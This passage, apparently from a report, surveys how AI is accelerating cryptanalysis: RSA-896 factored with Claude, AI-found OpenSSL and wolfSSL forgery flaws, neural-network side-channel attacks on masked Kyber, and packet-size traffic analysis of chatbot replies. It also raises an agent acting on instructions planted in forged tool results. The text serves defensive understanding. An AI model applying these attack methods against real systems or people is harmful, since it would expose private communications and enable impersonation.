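For a 256-bit key, this would cut the work by a factor of about seven trillion. A million machines, each performing a trillion steps per second, would need about 18 months instead of 11 trillion years. Real machines would take longer, because adding points on a curve is slower than testing a key for a symmetric cipher. Cook estimates that the energy for one attack might cost around $100 million, with rough calculations ranging from $10 million to $1 billion. Cryptographers would then call P-256 broken, although very few attackers could afford the attack.

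The rumoured cube-root attack would be a remarkable mathematical result. In 1997 the cryptographer Victor Shoup proved that an attack that uses only the rule for adding points needs about as many steps as the square root of the number of keys. A cube-root attack would have to use something else, such as the points' coordinates.

In the one known exception, an attacker can find a 256-bit key in about 2^85 steps, but only after a one-off calculation of about 2^171 steps for the curve, which nobody could carry out. The rumour doesn't specify whether the new algorithm needs similar preparation.

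A cube-root attack would explain the NSA guidance neatly, since P-384 would still have 128 bits of security and RSA would be unaffected. But the people spreading the rumour had probably read the guidance too, so the match is weak evidence for the rumour.

The same match has led to speculation that the NSA found the weakness long ago. Wang suspects that AI has rediscovered an attack the agency knew about by 2015, when it removed 256-bit curves from its approved list. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which counts against this, and the NSA has ordinary reasons to prefer larger keys because it protects secrets for decades. Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can settle the question.

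### The 896-bit RSA key

AI's progress on RSA is public. On 19 September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number from an old public factoring challenge. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit prime factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, the GPUs would otherwise have been idle.

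The underlying method, the number field sieve, dates from around 1990. It looks for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number to be factored. For 91, two such numbers are 10 and 3, because their squares, 100 and 9, both leave a remainder of 9. Their difference, 7, and their sum, 13, are the factors of 91.

Nobody can find such a pair directly for a large number. The sieve collects a huge set of partial relations involving only small primes, then solves an enormous system of equations to combine some of them into a pair of squares. Many processors can collect relations in parallel with little communication, so that stage suits GPUs well.

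Sixteen days earlier, on 3 September, Eric Lu had announced another record, the factoring of RSA-260, an 862-bit number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Lu works at the AI company Cognition, and he too used GPUs and AI agents (kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*).

The website *Is RSA broken?* classes these records as "faster engineering, not a math break". It estimates that a 2,048-bit key, the most common size, is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. That agrees with the standard formula for the number field sieve, which gives these figures when scaled up from Weis's 30 GPU-years:

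| Key size | Work compared with RSA-896 | Estimated computation |
|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 GPU-years |
| 1,024 bits | 30 times | 900 GPU-years |
| 2,048 bits | 3.5 × 10^10 times | 1 trillion GPU-years |
| 3,072 bits | 1.3 × 10^17 times | 4 × 10^18 GPU-years |

A million GPUs would need about a million years to factor one 2,048-bit key. The formula behind this estimate leaves out memory and some smaller factors, but the estimate would have to be wrong by many orders of magnitude for factoring that key to be practical.

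The second row is more worrying because Weis's 1,100 GPUs could factor a 1,024-bit key in about ten months, if they had enough memory for the equation-solving stage. Standards bodies abandoned keys of that size years ago, but a well-funded company could now break the key of any old device that still relies on one. Claude made a known attack faster, but faster software alone will not be enough to factor 2,048-bit keys, which would take a new factoring algorithm.

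### A new algorithm for discrete logarithms

A preprint posted on 24 November caused some alarm because it describes a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms, the kind of problem that elliptic-curve schemes depend on. The algorithm is deterministic, meaning it makes no random choices. In *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?"), Satoru Kanno (菅野) examines whether the algorithm defeats ECDSA, the standard elliptic-curve signature scheme.

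As with Smart's lattice attack, the threat to real keys depends on the algorithm's constants. A hypothetical algorithm that breaks an n-bit key in 2^(c × n / log₂ n) steps is subexponential for any constant c. For a 256-bit key, it takes 2^32 steps if c is 1, which a laptop could manage, and 2^160 if c is 5, far more than the 2^128 steps of the ordinary attack.

A subexponential attack on the standard curves would still matter in theory because, unlike RSA, these curves have had no known attack of that kind that runs on ordinary computers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention the preprint, and nothing public connects it to the weaknesses the two companies reported.

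### How serious is the warning?

Rob Joyce, a former senior NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the government's advice. According to Soghoian's summary, he considers the move to post-quantum cryptography a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, but they still want businesses to move quickly.

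The best argument for calm is that the US agencies, the NCSC and both AI companies, who know the details, all say there is no immediate threat to the general public. Panic can also do harm. Soghoian worries that a rushed upgrade could take important systems offline, and he cites the recent failure at the US aviation regulator as an example of what network changes can do.

Others think the warning itself is significant. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called it "quite rare" in an interview quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. The AI companies have also followed their own advice by moving the migration of their systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent,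 Google told the NSA they were making much faster progress on breaking encryption than expected.

In *擅长数学的AI，能否成为“解密高手”*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Hu Dingkun (胡定坤, 2026) describes an October dispute over a warning by Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation. Drake predicted that ECDSA might fail within months. He found it suspicious that the hundreds of mathematics manuscripts OpenAI had just released included no breakthroughs in cryptography.

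Yehuda Lindell, who leads the cryptography team at the exchange Coinbase, called it irresponsible to make such claims without evidence. He knew of no evidence that anyone had broken elliptic curves, though he did not rule out major progress by AI. His objection was fair at the time. If the December reports are correct, Drake was closer to the truth, but even he now says people with less than $10 million in cryptocurrency need not act yet.

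The argument against alarm depends mainly on the cost of an attack, which is one of the facts the companies and governments are withholding, so outsiders cannot check it. The argument also covers only the attacks these labs know about, and an improved attack could cost much less.

Even an attack that cost $100 million per key would be worthwhile against a few targets. A certificate authority's key is one of them, because whoever recovers it can impersonate any website to browsers that trust that authority. That may be why Chrome plans to start with those keys.

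## Can AI defeat encryption without breaking its mathematics?

AI helps attackers exploit three weaknesses that can remain even when an encryption scheme is mathematically sound. The code that runs the scheme can contain mistakes, the chip doing the calculation can leak the key through its power use, and the sizes of encrypted packets can reveal what a conversation is about. Coding mistakes are the most dangerous because one mistake can expose every system that runs the same software, but they are also quick to repair once someone reports them.

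### Errors in cryptographic libraries

Most programs rely on a shared library for encryption, such as OpenSSL, which protects much of the internet's traffic. On 27 January 2026 the OpenSSL project fixed twelve previously unknown flaws, and an AI system built by the security company AISLE had found all of them. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes the company as saying it also found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received 2025 identifiers. For at least one of the twelve, OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* also credits a researcher from another company.

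Specialists had studied this code for decades, yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* reports that some of the errors dated from 1998. The blog HackingPassion counts one error of high severity, one of moderate severity and ten of low severity. The high-severity error is a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into an area of memory than the area can hold. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-assisted cybersecurity team discovers 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities*, it could let an attacker run code on the machine remotely. The attacker may then be able to read keys straight from memory, however strong the cipher is.

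Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the HAWK and AES attacks, to find errors in several major cryptographic libraries. The best documented are in wolfSSL, a compact library for embedded devices. The worst let an attacker forge the certificates that websites and devices use to prove who they are.

To check a certificate signed with ECDSA, a library hashes the certificate and tests the signature against the digest. Anthropic's record *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes a flaw in how wolfSSL did this. wolfSSL chose the hashing step from a label inside the certificate, which an attacker can write, and the signature test from the certificate authority's key, but never checked that the two matched. A mismatched label made the library skip the hashing and test the signature against an empty digest. The signature was then not tied to the certificate's contents, so an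 attacker could forge a certificate for any website without solving the elliptic-curve problem.

INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity agency, rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2026-5194* (2026). The flaw affected only copies of wolfSSL that also had EdDSA or ML-DSA switched on, so adding a post-quantum scheme could make the old signatures forgeable. Careful testing is important during the migration because every added scheme brings more code and more ways for its parts to interact.

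The official vulnerability record at GCVE credits the discovery of the flaw to Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic. According to the security company Penligent, the developers merged a fix on 6 April and released a corrected version on 8 April, and the flaw became public the next day. Mythos also found a forgery flaw in wolfSSL's code for ECCSI, a less common signature scheme. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* explains that the library didn't check whether the two numbers in a signature were within the permitted range.

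*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model searches software for flaws. It first rates a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain flaws. Separate copies of the model then each read one file and run the program to test for suspected flaws. A final copy reviews each report and discards trivial ones. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings.

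These flaws are also much easier to check than the AES attack was. Standard tools detect memory errors automatically, and anyone can test a forgery flaw by seeing whether the library accepts a forged signature. When professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports across all kinds of software, they gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Repairs are slower. As of April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Mythos had found.

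### Reading a key from power use

A processor draws slightly different amounts of power depending on the data it handles. An attacker with a probe on the power supply, or an antenna close to the chip, can record these variations while the chip uses a private key. Each recording is called a trace.

Much of the research targets Kyber, the forerunner of ML-KEM. A device running Kyber decrypts each incoming ciphertext to a 256-bit message and derives the shared secret from it. The standard code then expands each message bit to a 16-bit value that is all zeros or all ones. One secret bit therefore changes 16 bits at once, which makes the secret bit easier to detect in the device's power use.

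The attacker gets a device identical to the victim's, runs it on known messages, and trains a neural network to tell from a trace whether each bit was 0 or 1. The attacker can then use the network to infer the bits from traces of the victim's device.

Reading one message exposes only one session. To recover the long-term private key, the attacker sends ciphertexts built so that each bit of the decrypted message depends on a single entry of the key. The device rejects these ciphertexts, but only after decrypting them and leaking the message bits. In ML-KEM-768 the key has 768 entries, each with five possible values. Each ciphertext reveals one bit of information about each of 256 entries, and distinguishing five values takes up to three bits, so even an attacker who reads every leaked bit correctly would need nine ciphertexts.

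Attackers don't need AI if the device has no protection. In *An Improved Two-Step Attack on Lattice-Based Cryptography*, Wang, Xu and Tian (2024) recovered full Kyber keys from at most 15 power traces in about ten minutes. They guessed parts of the key, kept the guesses whose predicted power use best matched the measurements, and found the rest of the key with a lattice attack.

### Attacks on protected chips

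The usual defence is masking, which splits each secret value into random shares. With two shares, the device represents the bit 0 as (0, 0) or (1, 1) and the bit 1 as (0, 1) or (1, 0), choosing at random each time. Either share alone looks random, so an attacker can't learn the bit from the power used to process that share.

But an attacker can combine measurements of both shares. If +1 stands for a high reading and −1 for a low one, the product of the two readings is +1 when the shares match and −1 when they differ, which reveals the bit. In practice, noise blurs the readings, so the attacker needs more traces. *A Second-Order Side-Channel Attack on Masked Kyber768*, from Ledger Donjon, the security lab of a cryptocurrency wallet maker, describes a successful attack of this kind on a masked version of ML-KEM-768, also without a neural network.

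If designers add more shares, a network has to learn the XOR of several hidden values, which is hard for gradient descent. Elena Dubrova, Kalle Ngo, Joel Gärtner and Ruize Wang overcame this in *Breaking a Fifth-Order Masked Implementation of CRYSTALS-Kyber by Copy-Paste*. They trained a network on a version with few shares, copied its weights into a larger network for one more share, and repeated this up to six shares. Their networks recovered individual message bits with more than 99% accuracy.

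With 99% accuracy per bit, the chance of getting all 256 bits right is only about 8%. If the attacker can measure the same decryption three times and take the majority answer for each bit, the chance rises to about 93%, provided the errors are independent.

Another proposed defence was bitslicing, which processes many bits in one instruction so that their signals overlap. In *A Side-Channel Attack on a Bitsliced Higher-Order Masked CRYSTALS-Kyber Implementation*, Wang, Brisfors and Dubrova still used neural networks to recover shared secrets and private keys from versions with two, three and four shares. The weak point was the step that converts shares combined by XOR into shares combined by addition.

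Noise gives some protection but not enough by itself. In *Full Secret Key Recovery of First-order Masked Crystals-Kyber implementation*, Ben El Haj Soulami, Connan and Duquesne (2026) simulated an attack on a two-share version of Kyber with a signal-to-noise ratio of only 0.67. They compensated for the noise by combining evidence from many chosen ciphertexts.

A more promising idea is to take away the attacker's control of the ciphertext. *Ciphertext Malleability in Lattice-Based KEMs as a Countermeasure to Side Channel Analysis* (2024) proposes that the device alter each ciphertext before decrypting it. This should hinder several known attacks on ML-KEM, but its effect on attacks that use neural networks depends on how the code leaks information.

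The attacker in these experiments needs to be next to the device, and usually needs an identical one for training. Most used the ARM Cortex-M4, a small processor common in embedded devices, so the results are most relevant to smart cards, hardware wallets and similar products. The secure processors that hold model weights face different physical attacks.

### Reading a chatbot's reply from packet sizes

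Traffic analysis requires neither a flaw in the code nor access to the device. The ciphers that protect web traffic hide the content of a message but not its length, because the ciphertext is as long as the plaintext plus a fixed amount. This matters little for a large file, but a chatbot usually sends its reply one token at a time, as the model generates it.

Suppose the reply is "You should see a doctor." and each message contains the text so far plus 100 bytes of other data. The messages are 103, 110, 114, 116, 123 and 124 bytes long. The differences between consecutive lengths are 7, 4, 2, 7 and 1, which are the lengths of the tokens after the first, counting the space before a word.

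Many sentences fit any given list of lengths. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) note in *What Was Your Prompt?* that a sentence with just two unknown nouns, one of four letters and one of five, has nearly 800,000 grammatical solutions. They treated the problem as translation and trained two language models to turn lengths into English. One reconstructs the first sentence of a reply, and the other reconstructs each later sentence using the previous reconstructed sentence as context. Training took about 12 days in total on one type of graphics card.

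Chatbots made this easier by starting their replies in predictable ways. On GPT-4 replies, the attack identified the topic of 55% of first sentences and came very close to the wording of 29%. The paper's abstract describes these as rates for responses, but the rates for whole replies were 38% and 5%.

The standard for success was also fairly low. A sentence about alcohol harming the liver counted as recovered when the model wrote that alcohol harms sleep. An eavesdropper would have learned that the user asked about alcohol and health, but not that the concern was the liver.

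Weiss and colleagues also tested captured network traffic, where services sometimes grouped tokens together:

| Service | Topic recovered, little grouping | Topic recovered, more grouping |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in a browser | 38% | 36% |
| OpenAI's GPT marketplace | 53% | 50% |
| OpenAI's API for developers | 18% | 18% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 41% | 30% |

The researchers examined 16 services and found that 11 were vulnerable and three more might have been. They told the companies, and Cloudflare responded by adding random-length padding to each message.

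### Whisper Leak

Grouping tokens hides their individual lengths, but the overall rhythm of a reply can still reveal its subject. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed this in *Whisper Leak* for 28 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their classifiers only had to detect whether a conversation was about the legality of money laundering, not recover its text.

They wrote 100 versions of that question, sent each one to every model 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. The classifiers used only packet sizes and timings, and were tested on versions of the question that were not in their training data. The score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that are flagged. It was above 97% for 17 of the 28 models and lowest, at 71% to 78%, for two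 Amazon models and a small Microsoft one.

A spy looking for a rare topic cares most about false alarms, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every target. They projected that for 17 models, the spy would catch a fifth of the targets with no false alarms (100% precision). For eight of these models, the spy would catch half of the targets with the same precision.

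Those projections rest on a small sample. For several models, precision at 50% recall is 10.5%, which is what a single false alarm in about 2,340 ordinary test conversations would produce. Even with no false alarms in a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1 in 780. At that rate, if an eavesdropper caught half the targets, only one in 27 flagged conversations would be a target. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's blog post on the attack, also warns that the precision figures are projections limited by the data.

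The experiment was easier than real surveillance in another way, because all the target questions were versions of one simple question, and such questions tend to get similar answers. Answers about a broad subject such as political dissent would vary more. But a real eavesdropper could collect more training data and watch the same user over many conversations, both of which should help.

### What the fixes achieve

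OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI adds a field of random, variable-length text to each message, and Microsoft and Mistral use similar padding. Some other providers declined to act or never replied. The iTnews article *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

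McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Even a few points of improvement make a large difference when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, Microsoft's version of this model scored 93.4% without padding. At that score, if a spy caught a tenth of the targets, about one in 43 of the spy's flags would be correct. This supports Microsoft's view that its padding removes the practical risk from this attack. Grouping five tokens worked much better on most of the other models tested. Sending fake packets doubles or triples the traffic.

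The defences may be weaker against an attacker who studies one application closely. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of building a chatbot service and found full defences in only one. Many smaller applications rely on another company's model, and their developers can't easily change how it sends text.

The attack starts with a database of the attacker's own conversations with the target application. The attacker finds those whose traffic looks most like the victim's, asks a language model to write a reply that fits the sizes observed in the victim's traffic, and works back to the likely question. On medical and legal applications, the attack recovered on average about 70% of the information in each conversation. Those subjects are narrow, which makes guessing easier than it would be for a general chatbot.

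AI agents' traffic also leaks information. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified with 97.7% accuracy which of ten models was replying, and with 76.7% accuracy which of six kinds of prompt it had received. For teams of agents, they identified which of ten types of task the team was doing, with up to 90.7% accuracy. They ran small open models on their own server and gave the classifier a fixed list of possible answers, so accuracy on the open internet would probably be lower.

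Switching to post-quantum cryptography doesn't stop these leaks, because the new key exchange still leaves packet sizes visible. Padding can't protect conversations recorded before the provider introduced it.

### Comparison with a mathematical break

| Route | Cost | Reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | Under $20,000 for a thousand AI runs on one large project | Every system with the flawed version | A software update |
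| Physical leakage | Measuring equipment, often a matching device for training | One device at a time | New code, sometimes new hardware |
| Traffic analysis | Modest computing and a position on the network | Any conversation the attacker can observe, but usually only its topic | Padding or grouping by the provider |
| Mathematical break | About $100,000 each to find the HAWK and AES attacks, plus the cost of running an attack | Potentially every key of the scheme | A different scheme or longer keys |

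These costs aren't strictly comparable. The OpenBSD search, for example, was not aimed at cryptographic code, and the HAWK and AES attacks don't expose anyone's data. But the costs still suggest that an attacker with a capable model would do better to look for programming errors first. A useful error costs less to find, takes less time to confirm, and may need hardly any computation to exploit.

Traffic analysis also requires few resources, but it reveals much less than breaking the key exchange, which would expose every word. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about finding unauthorised AI agents on company computers, an observer has to train a separate model for each agent and provider and still gets only a probable answer.

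The biggest difference is what happens to old data. An attacker using the wolfSSL flaw has to impersonate a website while the victim is connecting to it, so the update ends the danger and recorded traffic stays secret. But replacing a broken key exchange protects only new connections, and anyone who recorded the old ones can still decrypt them.

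## What would a break expose on data links?

The damage depends on which part of a connection fails. An attacker who breaks the key exchange can read old recordings of traffic. An attacker who can forge signatures can pose as a website or a software supplier from then on, but can't decrypt old recordings. Most web browsing already uses a post-quantum key exchange, while public websites still prove their identity with older signatures.

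### One connection, step by step

Suppose a patient opens a chatbot in a browser to ask about a test result. Before the question leaves the browser, the browser and the AI company's server carry out a TLS handshake. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, sets out the current rules. In simplified form, the connection works like this:

1. The browser and the server carry out a key exchange, then derive the session's encryption keys from the shared secret. With elliptic curves, each side sends the public half of a new key pair and keeps the private half.
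2. The server sends a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a particular public key belongs to the website. The server also signs the handshake with the matching private key, and the browser checks both signatures. Without this step, the browser would share a secret with someone but not know who.
3. The question and the reply travel under a symmetric cipher, usually AES.

The next table shows what an attacker gains if one part fails and the other two hold.

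| Broken part | Recorded conversations | New conversations | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key exchange | Readable | Readable, and open to tampering if the attack is fast enough | A recording that includes the handshake |
| Signature | Still secret | Readable and open to tampering | A position between user and server during the session |
| Symmetric cipher | Readable | Readable, perhaps open to tampering | A recording |

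### If the key exchange fails

Forward secrecy in TLS 1.3 prevents a thief who steals the server's signing key from using it to decrypt earlier sessions. It doesn't protect a recorded session from an attacker who can work out a private key from a public key, because the recording contains the public keys that both sides used in the key exchange.

Each full handshake should use new key pairs, so the attacker has to repeat the calculation for every session. But in an older mode of TLS 1.2, the browser encrypts the secret with the server's long-term RSA key, so anyone who breaks that key can read every session that used it.

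Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, tested how much one broken key exchange reveals. They modified standard software to log the private values that a quantum computer would recover. Using only those values and recorded packets, they decrypted sessions in TLS 1.2, TLS 1.3, SSH (used for remote login) and QUIC (a newer protocol that carries web traffic).

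Breaking one key exchange normally exposes one session, but two features of TLS 1.3 can expose more data. When a long session refreshes its keys, it derives the new keys from the old ones, so the attacker can derive them too. A server can also give the browser a ticket for reconnecting quickly. If the browser uses it to send data before completing a new key exchange, the earlier break exposes that data as well. SSH runs a new key exchange each time it refreshes its keys, so the attacker has to break each exchange separately.

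An old recording may also contain passwords and API keys, the secret strings that programs send to identify their accounts. If an API key still works when the attacker decrypts the recording, the attacker can use the account. Cloudflare (2026) therefore advises organisations to replace all such secrets once they have switched off the vulnerable cryptography.

### If the signature fails

An attacker who can forge the server's signature can sit between the patient and the AI company and complete a separate handshake with each. The browser accepts the forged signature as the company's. The attacker then decrypts each message, reads or changes it, and re-encrypts it for the other side. A post-quantum key exchange doesn't prevent this, because the attacker is a participant in both exchanges.

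The attacker has to be active while the patient is connected, which carries some risk of detection. Rescorla explains that the signing key doesn't help someone who only listens, as long as the two sides run a full key exchange.

An attacker with a server's private key can impersonate that website, but one with a certificate authority's private key can forge certificates for any website. A company that uses RSA is therefore still at risk from a break of elliptic curves, because browsers also trust authorities that sign with elliptic curves. Major browsers make forgery harder by requiring evidence that a certificate appears in public logs, but that evidence also relies on signatures, which the attacker might also be able to forge.

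### If the cipher fails

A practical attack on AES would expose recorded conversations regardless of how the two sides agreed on their keys, but it would have to work with the data an eavesdropper can get. The attack on seven-round AES that Claude Mythos Preview found needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts under one key. TLS 1.3 requires each side to change keys before it reaches a usage limit, which for AES in its usual mode is about 2^34.5 blocks. Even if real connections used seven-round AES, no TLS session would supply nearly enough data.

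### Harvest now, decrypt later

An attacker who expects to break a key exchange one day can record traffic now and wait, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications.

Anyone on a connection's route can record it, including an internet provider or the operator of a Wi-Fi network. Recording on a national scale requires broader access. Blanco-Romero and colleagues describe states tapping main fibre-optic cables or working with internet providers, which leaves no trace for the user to find. They don't estimate what that access costs, but they call the storage "economically trivial". The price of archiving data on a large scale has fallen by about 95% since 2010, although demand from AI has recently pushed storage prices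 up again.

The Quantum Insider's *What Is “Harvest Now, Decrypt Later” and Why Should You Care?* puts a petabyte of ordinary hard-drive space at under $20,000. If a recorded chatbot conversation takes up a megabyte, a generous figure for text, a petabyte holds a billion of them, and each costs 0.002 cents to store. One company that links networks together carried 68 exabytes in 2024. Storing all of it at the same price would cost about $1.4 billion, before backups and electricity. A large state could afford that, but it would have little reason to keep everything.

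The first message of a handshake normally reveals the website's name, so it is often easy for a spy to keep only connections to AI services. Packet sizes may also hint at which conversations are about a sensitive topic. An extension called Encrypted Client Hello hides the website's name, so the spy has to keep much more traffic.

Decrypting traffic costs more than recording it. If the rumoured attack on 256-bit elliptic curves exists and costs around $100 million per key, nobody will use it to read one patient's chat, though someone might pay that much to learn a government's negotiating position. But recorded traffic remains on disk while attacks get cheaper, and a method that did most of its computation once for a whole curve could make each further session affordable to decrypt.

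The risk to recorded traffic depends on how long its content stays sensitive. According to the cryptographer Michele Mosca, data is at risk if x + y > z, where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years it will take to replace the vulnerable encryption, and z is the number of years until an attack exists. Suppose a law firm's conversations with an AI service must stay secret for 20 years, the service takes two years to upgrade, and an attack arrives in ten. The last vulnerable conversation takes place in year 2 and stays sensitive until year 22, so an attacker who recorded it has 12 years in which reading it would do harm.

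Medical conversations can stay sensitive for a patient's whole life, and genetic results also concern relatives. Government users may need secrecy for decades. Company source code usually loses its commercial value sooner, but an old copy can reveal flaws in software still in use. Model weights sent between data centres raise the same problem.

### Agents and software updates

Forgery is a greater danger than eavesdropping when a connection carries commands. An AI agent may read a user's email, query a company database and change source code, each through a separate connection to a remote tool. An eavesdropper who decrypts those connections learns what the agent did. An attacker who impersonates the database can also send the agent false results, or results containing planted instructions, and the agent might act on them before anyone checks.

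The attacker can also impersonate the agent. Many services accept a signed token as proof that a user has logged in, and a forged token would let the attacker give commands directly. Simple API keys are random strings with no signature to forge, so the main danger is an eavesdropper who breaks the key exchange and copies the API key.

Software updates usually depend on one signing key for a whole product. Each device comes with the supplier's public key and installs any update whose signature that key verifies. An attacker who recovers the private key can sign a malicious update, but still has to get it to the devices, for example by impersonating the supplier's server. According to Cloudflare, automatic updates would then let the attacker run code on the devices remotely.

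A supplier's signing key, like a certificate authority's key, could justify even an attack that costs $100 million. Cloudflare made a similar argument in April, saying that while quantum computers are scarce and slow, attackers will go after long-lived keys that give lasting access, such as those of certificate authorities and software suppliers. Once attacks are fast, a spy may prefer to decrypt recorded traffic, because the victim cannot notice. The same reasoning applies to an expensive attack that runs on ordinary computers, so the secret weaknesses that AI companies reported in December make securing signatures more urgent than it seemed when any attack looked distant.

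Suppliers can change their signing scheme without waiting for browsers, and Ryan reports that some systems already use ML-DSA to sign software. Equipment with a verification key fixed in its hardware is harder to repair. DiMolfetta reports an NSA warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, and fixed keys may be one reason for that warning.

### How much traffic has post-quantum protection?

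Martin reports that the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse said on 3 December that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. The best global figure comes from Cloudflare. According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026), 73% of human connections to Cloudflare's network now use a post-quantum key exchange, up from just over 50% in October 2025 and over 65% in April 2026.

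Nearly all of this is the hybrid of ML-KEM-768 and the elliptic-curve scheme X25519. It spread quickly because browsers and large hosting companies could turn it on for everyone through software updates.

Surveys that count websites or servers give much lower figures for post-quantum adoption than those that count traffic. *Mind the Gap* (2026) scanned the same 684,494 popular domains three times. *Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors* (2026) examined 4,665 UK organisations, and *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS* (2026) scanned servers by IP address. *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), from Cloudflare, gives a figure for customers' own servers behind Cloudflare's network.

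| Measurement | Date | Share with post-quantum key exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Human connections to Cloudflare | December 2026 | 73% |
| Popular domains | March 2026 | 49% |
| UK organisations' web services | August 2026 | 44% |
| Web servers, by IP address | November 2026 | 9% |
| UK organisations' mail servers | August 2026 | 6% |
| Cloudflare customers' own servers | October 2025 | 3.7% |

The figures are compatible because a few companies carry most of the traffic. In the UK survey, one provider accounted for 69.7% of the web services and 98.4% of the mail servers that supported post-quantum key exchange. The share of popular domains supporting it rose from 31% to 47% between July and November 2025, then only to 49% by March 2026. The first rise, about 110,000 domains in four months, probably came from a few large providers, leaving the slower upgrades to other operators.

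The figures for Cloudflare's traffic also cover only part of the route. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains that a browser connects to Cloudflare, which may then open a separate connection to the website's own server. The first link can have post-quantum protection when the second does not, and a spy needs to record only the weaker one. Cloudflare's headline figure also excludes automated traffic. Agents connect through software libraries rather than a browser, so their protection depends on how recently someone updated those libraries.

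In the scan by IP address, which covered seven kinds of service, 53% of the servers that responded chose X25519 or P-256 alone, so a break of 256-bit elliptic curves could expose their connections. Another 2.6% chose the hybrid, and 43% didn't support TLS 1.3, so they can't use the hybrid without a larger upgrade. These percentages count servers, many of them little used, so they are a poor measure of the share of connections at risk.

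### Why certificates lag behind

The 73% of connections with a post-quantum key exchange still use certificates signed with older algorithms. *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (2026) found that 56.9% of certificates used RSA signatures, 43.1% used ECDSA, and none used post-quantum signatures. The UK survey also found no post-quantum certificates.

For years it made sense to upgrade key exchange before signatures, because an attacker can't use a future forgery to impersonate a website today. The other reason is that post-quantum signatures are larger. The five signatures and two public keys in a typical web handshake take up about 450 bytes with P-256, but would take up 14,724 bytes with the smallest version of ML-DSA. Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that simply swapping in the new signatures would break about 5% of connections on real networks.

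Cloudflare, Google and the certificate authority Let's Encrypt are working on a more compact design, Merkle Tree Certificates. An authority collects many certificates and hashes each one. It hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one value remains, which it signs once for the whole batch. A website proves that its certificate is in the batch by sending the neighbouring hash at each level, and the browser recomputes the final value from the certificate and these hashes.

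For a batch of about a million certificates (2^20), the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. The handshake still needs one ML-DSA public key and one signature from the server, which brings the total to about 4,400 bytes. This works only if the browser has already received the signed value for the batch. Otherwise, the website must send a longer certificate that includes the large signatures.

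In December Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research. It aims to be ready to issue the new certificates by the end of March 2027, but GeekRadar notes that Cloudflare still needs approval before Chrome will trust them.

Issuing post-quantum certificates won't stop forgery by itself. Websites will have to keep older certificates for visitors with old browsers, and an attacker could show a forged older certificate to any browser that still accepts one. Cloudflare proposes letting a website tell browsers to accept only post-quantum certificates from it in future, much as websites can already tell browsers to use only encrypted connections.

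## What would a break expose of model weights?

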